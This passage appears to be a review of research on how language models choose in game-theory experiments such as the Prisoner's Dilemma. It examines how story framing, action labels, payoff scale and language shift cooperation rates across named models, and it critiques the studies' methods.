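In one of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over drones that can kill without human confirmation. Each side must either accept verifiable limits or accelerate deployment. The best outcome for the minister is to accelerate while the rival accepts limits. Mutual limits come second, mutual acceleration third, and accepting limits alone last. Payoffs of 8, 4, −4 and −8, chosen here for illustration, preserve this order.

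| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Story | The minister's situation and the four outcomes, in words |
| Story with payoffs | The same situation, with a number for each outcome |
| Bare table | "Action A", "Action B" and the numbers, with no minister, rival or weapons |

Accelerating is the dominant strategy in every version. A player who accelerates gets 8 instead of 4 if the rival chooses limits, and −4 instead of −8 if the rival accelerates. Nash accuracy therefore counts mutual acceleration as correct, with a combined payoff of −8, while utilitarian accuracy counts mutual limits as correct, with a combined payoff of 8. When given the story, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

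Another version could list "accelerate" before "limit". Cobben and colleagues tested option order only in Coordination games, but Robinson and Burden ran an equivalent test for the Prisoner's Dilemma by swapping the labels.

### What changed when the numbers appeared

Adding explicit payoffs to the stories had a moderate effect. Averaged over the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, Nash accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points and utilitarian accuracy fell by 10.6. In the earlier version of the paper, the rise was 6.2 points and the fall was 4.1, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

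Removing the story had a much larger effect. Fourteen models had a mean Nash accuracy of 0.912 on the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas when shown only the payoff tables, compared with about 0.29 on the stories. (The fifteenth model, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available.) The table below shows how often both copies of a model made the same choice, with the story result first and the payoff-table result second.

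| Model | Both defected | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% → 100% | 98% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% → 100% | 59% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% → 100% | 18% → 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% → 100% | 2% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 5% → 30% | 79% → 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% → 50% | 84% → 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% → 100% | 77% → 0% |

Grok changed little because it already defected in the stories. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stayed far below full Nash accuracy on the tables.

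Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, probably didn't get its perfect score in the Prisoner's Dilemma by calculation. With bare tables, its utilitarian accuracy fell from 100% to 0% in No Conflict, where the best action is obvious, while its two copies now matched every time in Coordination. A model that always picked the same label would produce this pattern, and would also get full marks in the Prisoner's Dilemma if that label usually stood for defection.

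Results in the other games changed less consistently. In Chicken, average utilitarian accuracy rose by 2 points on the bare tables. In the Stag Hunt, it fell by 11 points, although it rose by 20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The large shift toward defection on bare tables is therefore specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is the dominant strategy.

In the Coordination stories, randomising the order of the options lowered the rate at which the two copies matched by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 11 models. The drop ranged from 3.4 points for GPT-5.1 to 21.1 for Qwen3 30B. With the order randomised, GPT-4o's copies matched 52% of the time, about the 50% expected from random choice.

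Picking the first option can be a sensible way to coordinate, though Cobben and colleagues treat it as a bias. Two players who cannot talk need something that stands out to both of them, which game theorists call a focal point. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons that "Alpha" comes first in the alphabet and in the text, so the other side will probably choose it too. Randomising the order removes part of that clue. The label effect in Robinson and Burden's stories cannot be justified this way, because matching the other player has no value in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

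### Does the story change the stakes?

Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in almost every story and defected in every table. One of two possible explanations is that a model calculates when given numbers but follows social norms, such as restraint and caution, when given a story. On this view, the story is only a description, and a consistent player would ignore it. The robustness score of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues is based on this assumption.

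The other explanation is that the story contains reasons to cooperate that the table leaves out. An arms race in autonomous weapons endangers civilians, who have no payoffs because they are not players. The two states will also deal with each other again, and each may be able to check whether the other keeps to its limits. In game theory, payoffs include everything a player cares about, so an adviser who cares about these things is facing a different game from the one in the table.

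A small calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose the adviser subtracts *h* points for each side that accelerates, to account for harm to civilians:

- If the rival limits, limiting gives 4 and accelerating gives 8 − *h*.
- If the rival accelerates, limiting gives −8 − *h* and accelerating gives −4 − 2*h*.

Limiting is better in both cases when *h* is greater than 4. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes Harmony, so the adviser who recommends limits has made no strategic mistake.

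However, the minister's ranking may already include such costs. The text mentions moral costs and the risk of misfires, yet accelerating alone is still the minister's best outcome, so an adviser who simply serves the minister should recommend accelerating. But the prompt doesn't specify whether an adviser may give more weight to civilians than the minister does.

The results count against the simplest form of the first explanation, that numbers are enough to make models calculate. If they were, adding numbers to the stories should have produced much of the effect of the bare tables. Even if the whole 7.7-point rise from adding them came from the Prisoner's Dilemma and none from Chicken, the rise in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be only about 14 points, compared with about 62 for the bare tables. Most of the change came from removing the story. This doesn't show that the story had supplied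 norms or reasons, because the bare tables also replaced meaningful action names with letters and made the task look like a textbook exercise, whose standard answer a model may remember.

Failure to recognise the game is not a good explanation either, at least for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the type of game correctly 91% of the time and the equilibrium 87% of the time, yet when two copies of it played each other, both defected in only 9% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. In *Framing the Game*, how often a model cooperated differed only slightly depending on whether its justification mentioned game theory.

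Cobben and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of four models. When the pair reached the best joint outcome, arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 17 percentage points less common, arguments about fairness to the worse-off player were 11 points more common, and arguments about AI safety were 10 points more common. These differences fit both explanations, because a model that weighs the danger to civilians could write the same sentence as one that repeats a learned norm about safety. The comparison also pools all six games, so the differences partly reflect which games tend to produce the best joint outcome.

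Two other studies help separate the effect of payoffs from the effect of the story. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) varied whether agents had assigned personas and whether they could see the payoffs. In scenarios where the equilibrium was bad for everyone, only the Qwen models reached it often, and only with visible payoffs and no personas. The 7-billion-parameter model reached it 39.6% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 88.6%. For these models, seeing the payoffs mattered but did not override an assigned role. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) presented repeated games as a chief executive's financial decisions, keeping the payoffs and history the same. The main findings, including those on how well models infer an opponent's strategy, did not change. A superficial business story that adds no new stakes may have little effect when models can still see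 the payoffs.

Neither of the two large story collections can show whether stories change choices by invoking norms or by implying extra stakes. Robinson and Burden showed that a story's details can change choices a great deal, but they did not compare the stories with a payoff table alone, and a player may care more about an ally's outcome than an enemy's. Cobben and colleagues made that comparison, but removing the story removed both the norms and the extra stakes. A better test would keep one story fixed and raise the payoff for defecting. A model that weighs the stakes should eventually defect, whereas one that follows a norm of restraint should keep cooperating. Another test would state in the prompt that the payoffs already include all harm to third parties. If a model still cooperated, extra stakes would be a less plausible explanation.

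## Action names, payoff size and language

Renaming the two actions, multiplying the payoffs by ten or translating the instructions into another language can each change how often a model cooperates. These changes leave the game itself the same and, unlike a new story, add no obvious new stakes.

### From Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They used Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The system prompt described a rational agent that wants the highest total payoff, and the models answered with one word at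 temperature 0.7.

The first prompt named the game, mentioned that both players defect in equilibrium and called the actions Cooperate and Defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then disguised the game step by step:

1. They removed the remark about the equilibrium.
2. They replaced the game's name with a neutral title, "Two-Player Decision Task".
3. They doubled every payoff and added 1, which gives 11, 7, 3 and 1 and leaves every best reply unchanged.
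4. They renamed the actions Circle and Square.

The table gives the first player's average cooperation rate.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named game, equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral title | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral title, new payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
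| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated at or near 100% when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When the actions were called Circle and Square, they played a mix of the two that varied widely between runs. The disguised versions had only three to five runs each at this temperature, so the difference between 89% and 100% means little, but the drop in the last row is much larger.

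The smallest model (8B) responded to the name of the game instead. At temperature 0, it cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt said "Prisoner's Dilemma" and in 100% when the title was neutral, with the same payoffs and action names. At temperature 0.7, it cooperated in only 51% of rounds under the neutral title, with large differences between runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model defected because it recognised a famous game, not because it had compared the payoffs.

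The last row also looks different at temperature 0, where the 8B model and Qwen 72B chose the cooperative action in every round even after it was renamed. That action was apparently always called Circle and listed first, so a bias toward that word or position would be indistinguishable from cooperation.

However, the larger models' choices depended on their opponent as well as on the action names. When one of them played the named game against the 8B model, both sides soon defected almost all the time, whereas any two of the larger models kept cooperating. Asking the models to think step by step before answering also weakened the effect. Llama 70B then defected in nearly every round against its copy, and the two Qwen models mostly defected too, though their runs varied. The near-total cooperation therefore occurred only when the models gave one-word answers and both players started out cooperating.

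To test whether neutral names lead to better strategy, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random whole-number payoffs and randomised which action was called Circle. In the six games that were social dilemmas of the same kind as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds. They state that no model settled on cooperation in any of the six at temperature 0.7, but their results include one in which the 8B model cooperated 95% of the time. The payoffs also differed from those of the original game and were often lopsided, so the lower rates can't be attributed to the names alone.

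The models did not play well under neutral framing either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far each pair's action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium, on a scale where 0 is an exact match and two players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma score 2. Qwen 72B came within 0.1 in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen 32B in 17%, Llama 8B in 8% and Llama 70B in none. The cut-off is strict, since two players who each depart from their equilibrium action in one round out of ten score 0.2. Cobben and colleagues found far more defection using plain tables with actions labelled A and B, but most of their models were newer and each made only a single choice.

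### Looking for the cause inside the model

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 8B. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers kept for every token, and the model converts this list into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion after each layer to see which word the model would favour if it stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used it to compare only the words Cooperate and Defect, in prompts with an invented history in which both players had always defected.

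In Llama 8B, Defect was ahead for the first 24 layers. The share for Cooperate then climbed to 95% before the last layer cut it to 39%. It climbed to 97% in both Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, and ended at 82% and 59% respectively. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this late rise a "cooperative override". They argue that it happens in all three models, and that which models cooperate depends on how much the last layer cuts the share. The late rise disappeared when the actions were named Circle and Square, which fits the behaviour of the larger models. The rise was also present in a version of Llama 8B without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create it.

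The link between these readings and the models' choices is weaker than the paper claims. Llama 8B had almost the same internal profile in all four versions with the original action names, ending between 36% and 39% for Cooperate, although its cooperation at temperature 0 was 2% in one and 100% in another. Llama 70B had the most cooperative final reading but defected most after step-by-step reasoning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the final readings rank the three models in the same order as their play after such reasoning, but they count Llama 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when on their own scale it means almost constant defection. The readings also compare two words that Llama 8B was not about to write, since its continuation of these prompts began "Please respond with your answer".

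Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then altered Llama 8B's internal numbers. They had compared the model's internal state on contrasting prompts to extract a direction, which is a fixed pattern across those numbers. At layer 22, they set the strength of this pattern to twenty different values. As the strength increased, the reading for Cooperate rose at every step, from 0% to 93%, and the text that followed remained fluent. This intervention is better evidence of cause than the lens, because it shows that changing the pattern changes the reading.

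This experiment does not show that the pattern is special. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction three times on new prompts, and each time got a direction almost at right angles to the original. Setting the new direction to its highest value never raised Cooperate above 51%. They also tried three random directions as a control. Moving two of these from the lowest value to the highest changed the Cooperate reading from 79% to 11% and from 86% to 4%, nearly as large a swing as the original produced. The finding that the larger models' cooperation depended on two words is better supported than the explanation that a single internal circuit produces this behaviour.

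### Why the size of the payoffs should not matter

In their third step, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the payoffs without changing the game. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built their whole experiment on this kind of change in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They described a Prisoner's Dilemma as a criminal interrogation in which each player should keep their own penalty as low as possible. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 6 each. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by a constant *k*, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000.

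Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p*. The expected penalties are:

- for cooperating, *k*(2*p* + 10(1 − *p*)) = *k*(10 − 8*p*)
- for defecting, *k* × 6(1 − *p*) = *k*(6 − 6*p*)

Cooperating therefore carries an expected penalty *k*(4 − 2*p*) higher than defecting. This difference is positive for every *p*, whatever the size of *k*. Scale also makes no difference in repeated play without a known end, because *k* cancels out of the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) above which two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation. A player who minimises expected penalties should make the same choices at every scale.

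Two kinds of player could reasonably respond to payoff size, and both should cooperate less as the penalties grow. One has a fixed reason to cooperate that the payoff table leaves out, such as loyalty to the partner, worth, say, 3 points. This player would cooperate at *k* = 0.01, where cooperating loses it at most 0.04 points, but defect at *k* = 10, where cooperating loses it at least 20. The other kind responds noisily to the payoffs, as LLaMa-2 may have done, and makes fewer errors as each error loses it more points.

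### What happened to cooperation

Han and colleagues tested five commercial models, each playing ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt included the number of rounds, and the players could not exchange messages. They ran 200 dyads for each model at each of the ten scales, 10,000 in all, at temperature 1. The table shows the cooperation rates at five of the scales, and its last column shows the difference between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

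| Model | *k* = 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 40% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 68% | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 87% | 64 |

Ten rates will differ somewhat by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the dyads 2,000 times and recalculated the range between the highest and lowest rates each time. A range as large as the observed one was very rare in the shuffled data for Claude (*p* = 0.0025) and never occurred for the other four models.

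GPT and Grok cooperated more as the penalties grew, the opposite of what loyalty or costly errors would produce. Grok's cooperation rate did not rise steadily. It was 88% at *k* = 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000, a pattern easier to explain as a response to particular numbers than to the stakes. Averaging the models hides most of this variation. The combined rate moved by only 15 percentage points over the ten scales because some models' rates rose where others' fell.

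For every model except Qwen, the scale made a large difference even in the first round, before the models had any history to react to. Grok's first-round rate varied by 76 points and Gemini's by 37. Something in the initial prompt must therefore have contributed, and Han and colleagues list several possible causes: the story and the personality instructions do not grow with the penalties, models represent fractions differently from whole numbers, each company trains its models differently, and the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. A small test with Gemini makes number formatting a less likely cause. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while going from *k* = 0.1 to *k* = 1 in the same format changed it by almost 10.

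Han and colleagues always labelled defection as option A. A constant preference for A would lower every cooperation rate without creating differences between payoff scales. But a preference that grew stronger when the numbers looked unfamiliar could create such differences, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

### Personalities and languages

Each cooperation rate in the table is an average over agents, half of them told "You are cooperative" and half "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Grok and Qwen did so at every scale. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, by 21 and 22 percentage points, while the instruction made almost no difference for GPT. Over the whole experiment, Qwen agents cooperated 7% of the time when told they were cooperative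 and 80% when told they were selfish.

For a suspect under interrogation, "cooperate" could mean cooperating with the partner or with the police, and Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Grok took it in the second sense. If so, this is another case in which a model responds to a word more than to the payoffs. Qwen's overall rate of about 43% is also misleading, because hardly any of its agents had a rate close to that.

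The prompts came in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For four of the five models, cooperation rates varied most across the ten payoff scales when the prompts were in English. Grok's rate in English ranged from 14% to 100%, while Qwen's in French varied by only 8 points. No language produced the most cooperation in every model. Vietnamese prompts produced Claude's lowest cooperation rate and Grok's highest.

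The translations were not equivalent, however. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties but then told the player to maximise its reward. Read literally, this makes Option B the dominant choice. A player who wants large numbers gets 10 rather than 6 by choosing B when the partner chooses A, and 2 rather than 0 when the partner chooses B. Han and colleagues would record that player as a perfect cooperator. This makes comparisons between these two languages and the others unreliable. The wording stayed the same at all ten scales, so it can't by itself explain why scale mattered within a language.

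### A population in which scale does matter

Han and colleagues also calculated what would happen in a population that adapts to the same payoffs. Its 100 members each follow one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which keeps an action that has just done well and changes one that has not. From time to time a member compares its results with another's and may copy that member's rule. The chance of copying is:

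1 / (1 + e^(−0.1*kd*))

Here *d* is how many points per round the other member is ahead when *k* = 1. With a lead of one point, the chance of copying is about 50% at *k* = 0.01, 73% at *k* = 10 and nearly 100% at *k* = 100. Larger payoffs make members copy the higher-earning rule more reliably, without changing which rule that is. In this population, players make occasional mistakes and constant defectors exploit the other rules, so defection spreads faster as *k* rises. The long-run share of constant defectors is 27% at *k* = 0.01, 61% at 1, 97% at 10 and nearly 100% from 100 upwards.

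On average, the language models moved in the opposite direction from the baseline. Han and colleagues matched each agent's ten moves to the rule they most resembled, and the share closest to constant defection fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest. GPT and Grok account for this fall. The shares for Claude, Qwen and Gemini rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, much less than the baseline did.

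Members of the baseline population change their rules by copying successful ones, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed during the experiment, so the baseline is not a prediction of how the models would behave. The comparison shows that GPT and Grok did not behave like a population under stronger pressure to earn points, but it does not show that they had a preference for cooperation that grew with the stakes.

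### Good estimates, poor choices

A change in wording could affect how a model understands the situation, or only how it turns that understanding into an action. To separate the two, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* had language models play repeated games with random payoffs against an opponent who chose between A and B with fixed probabilities. It trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from a language model's internal activations just before the model acted.

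The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the language models gave when asked, even when the researchers changed the names of the actions or the order of the prompt. The paper calls these estimates "internal beliefs". Although the information was available to the model, the term is a little too strong, because such an estimate is close to a count of the opponent's past moves, and a probe trained on the plain history did almost as well.

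The models made poor use of their internal estimates of the opponent's play. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. That figure counts small gains along with large ones, but the shortfall was large for Llama 3.1 70B. It achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while best replies to its internal estimate would have achieved nearly all of it.

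Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability, which varied widely, when B was the best reply. In Robinson and Burden's label test, the letter and its place in the list changed together. Here the researchers varied them separately, and the preference followed the letter. Writing the internal estimate into the prompt made the choices more even but did not reliably raise payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

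### What swapping the labels can repair

The usual remedy is to let A stand for cooperation in half of the runs and for defection in the other half. For example, a model might pick A out of habit in 30% of its choices and, in the other 70%, follow a real tendency to cooperate 80% of the time.

- If A means cooperate, it cooperates in 30% + 70% × 0.8 = 86% of choices.
- If B means cooperate, it cooperates in 70% × 0.8 = 56%.

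Averaging the two rates gives 71%. This stops the habit from consistently favouring one action, but the result is still below the model's real tendency of 80%. The habit pulls every average towards 50%, which makes models look more alike than they are. A model that always picked A would score 50%, as if it were undecided. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the two rates separately, because the gap between them, 30 points here, shows the size of the habit.

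Swapping action labels is less useful for measuring stability in a repeated game. If an agent always picks A, swapping the labels between games would bring its average cooperation to 50% but leave its switching rate at 0, so its habit of picking A would still look like a steady strategy. Swapping them between rounds would create the opposite error, because the same agent would seem to switch between cooperation and defection. This matters for the study of cheap talk by Lorè and colleagues, in which A always stands for cooperation.

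Swapping action names also cannot remove the effect of a word's meaning. An experimenter can safely swap Circle and Square, but swapping Cooperate and Defect gives each action a misleading name. That would still be a useful test of the larger Llama and Qwen models, since it would force them to choose between the word "Cooperate" and the action that is best for both players. Randomly assigned neutral names avoid the problem, but the results are then weak evidence of how a model behaves when its real options have names like "honour the contract" and "withdraw". Experimenters also have to vary the size of the payoffs and check translations separately, because rearranging labels corrects for neither.

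## Repeated games without messages

Experiments without messages show how steady and how cooperative models are when they can only watch each other act.

### Grudges and turn-taking

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 ten-round games with one another. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the history so far and the number of rounds. GPT-4 scored best overall, earning 87% of the highest possible payoff in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type and 80% in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because what two sensible players can earn differs between games.

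In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. But when a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected from the second round to the end, as grim trigger would. It earned 90 points against this partner, whereas tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation in the third round and earned 74. GPT-4 still kept defecting when Akata and colleagues changed the action names and the order of the options. It resumed cooperating only when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

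Battle of the Sexes describes a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed, and if they go separately, neither gets anything. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, which gives each of them an average of 8.5 points a round. Akata and colleagues programmed a partner to alternate, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. The two matched in only five of the ten rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by alternating too.

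GPT-4 could predict the alternating partner's moves but failed to act on its predictions. It coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. When GPT-4 played with people, the same request led to more coordination and joint cooperation, and the people more often believed that their partner was human.

### Cooperation rates in 25 models

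Akata and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and six others, such as contributing to a public good or sharing a limited resource. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The options were labeled with neutral letters, assigned at random.

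Sixteen models, mostly small and cheap, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, which were larger, played only against the fixed strategies, once per combination, and account for about 3,900 of the 51,906 games.

Average cooperation across all ten cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso mislabels these figures in one place as Prisoner's Dilemma rates.

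The models differed much less in other kinds of game. Affonso measures the differences with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, a score based on games that reward thinking several steps ahead. The published averages give a coefficient of about 0.5 for cooperation. Affonso instead calls the difference in cooperation "48-fold", but that ratio is large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero.

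The models' scores were similar, but not necessarily good. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and one of the six games used to calculate them was matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to differ. Twenty of the 25 models also scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, which in Chicken (the Snowdrift game) measures how often a player refuses to give way.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among the 25 published averages, while sorting them at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

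Differences between partners also distort the comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that faced other models as well as fixed strategies, cooperated 40% of the time, less than Opus 4.6. After a partner cooperated, Haiku cooperated in 69% of rounds and Opus in 93%. After a partner defected, both cooperated in about 5%. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in 50%. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, which would close almost half the gap. This estimate is rough because partners such as tit-for-tat copy the model's moves, so how often they cooperate depends partly on the model itself.

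GPT-5 Nano's low rate has no such explanation. It cooperated in 2% of rounds after a partner cooperated and 1% after a partner defected.

### Successive generations

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI models and rose across Google's. The OpenAI series mixes models of different sizes, so the table below separates them by size. Within each row, the models faced the same kinds of partner.

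| Model line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3% → GPT-4.1 38.5% → GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1% → GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7% → GPT-5.3 23.0% → GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3% → 2.5 28.5% → 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2% → 3.1 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 69.0% → 4.6 70.9% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 70.4% → 4.6 71.5% |

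Cooperation clearly fell in both of OpenAI's lines of small models and rose in Google's Flash line. The larger models do not continue either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. A new version can therefore behave very differently from the one it replaces, but these results do not show whether the next version will cooperate more or less.

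The published rates imply that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

### Defecting in the last round

Defecting in a known last round requires only the first step of backward induction. Full backward induction leads to defection from the first round. The table shows cooperation rates in three of the ten rounds for some of the larger models in Affonso's study, averaged over the cooperation games.

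| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 of its games. Affonso compares this with a theory by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a player cooperates to keep a good reputation while it is still useful and exploits it at the end. The text that the Gemini 3 models wrote before choosing fits this theory. They often mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round, then turned to strategy and defection.

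This is also the best possible play against some partners. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates against a tit-for-tat partner earns 30 points. Defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting in the last two earns 30. The best player therefore cooperates in 90% of rounds and has a switching rate of one in nine, although its behaviour is not erratic.

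Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasons still mention fairness in round 10. But Affonso accepts that the models may not have considered that the game was about to end, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

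In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had the models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in all 15 possible pairings, including with copies of themselves. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games, while the other four (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) still cooperated in every round.

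The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro may reflect a change between generations, but the experiments also differed. Pal and colleagues required models to answer with a single letter and no explanation, whereas Affonso let them write out their reasons first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made several models defect more.

### Inferring a strategy from single replies

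Different rules can produce the same cooperation rate. Affonso tried to identify each model's rule from how often it cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. Affonso classes models that almost never cooperated after a defection, such as Gemini 3 Flash, as "grudge-holders". But tit-for-tat also defects right after a defection. It differs from grim trigger only in what it does once the partner cooperates again, and the two rates do not isolate that case.

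Pal and colleagues described a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to each model and asked for its next move, rather than watching whole games. They asked 50 times in each of five situations: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes. The five cooperation rates define a memory-1 strategy, a rule that depends only on the previous round. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

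| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The fourth column of counts separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because after a round in which the player defected and its partner cooperated, tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects. GPT-4o's replies match grim trigger. Claude's replies match a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only after a partner has exploited it. Gemini is close to win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama is close to a generous version of tit-for-tat that sometimes overlooks a defection.

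These rules also predict how stable a pair's behavior would be. Two copies of Claude or GPT-4o would cooperate in every round. Two copies of Gemini would both open with cooperation in about 67% of games (0.82 × 0.82) and then keep cooperating. In the other games they would soon reach mutual defection, after which each would try cooperation 42% of the time. Both have to try in the same round to restore cooperation, which would take about eight rounds on average. Over ten rounds, such a pair would change actions often, even though both agents followed a fixed rule and exchanged no messages.

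The method cannot distinguish cooperation from a preference for the letter L or the first position, because cooperation was always option L and always came first. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, so collecting 50 answers to one prompt mainly tested whether the answer was repeatable. One round of history may also be too little to show what rule a model follows. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

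Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently in two experiments. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's, it cooperated in 14% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. Affonso describes this tendency to cooperate more after defection as part of the model's "strategic personality". The experiments used different games, temperatures, action labels and amounts of history, any of which could explain the contradiction. A strategy inferred in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

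### Shorter games, larger temptations and added instructions

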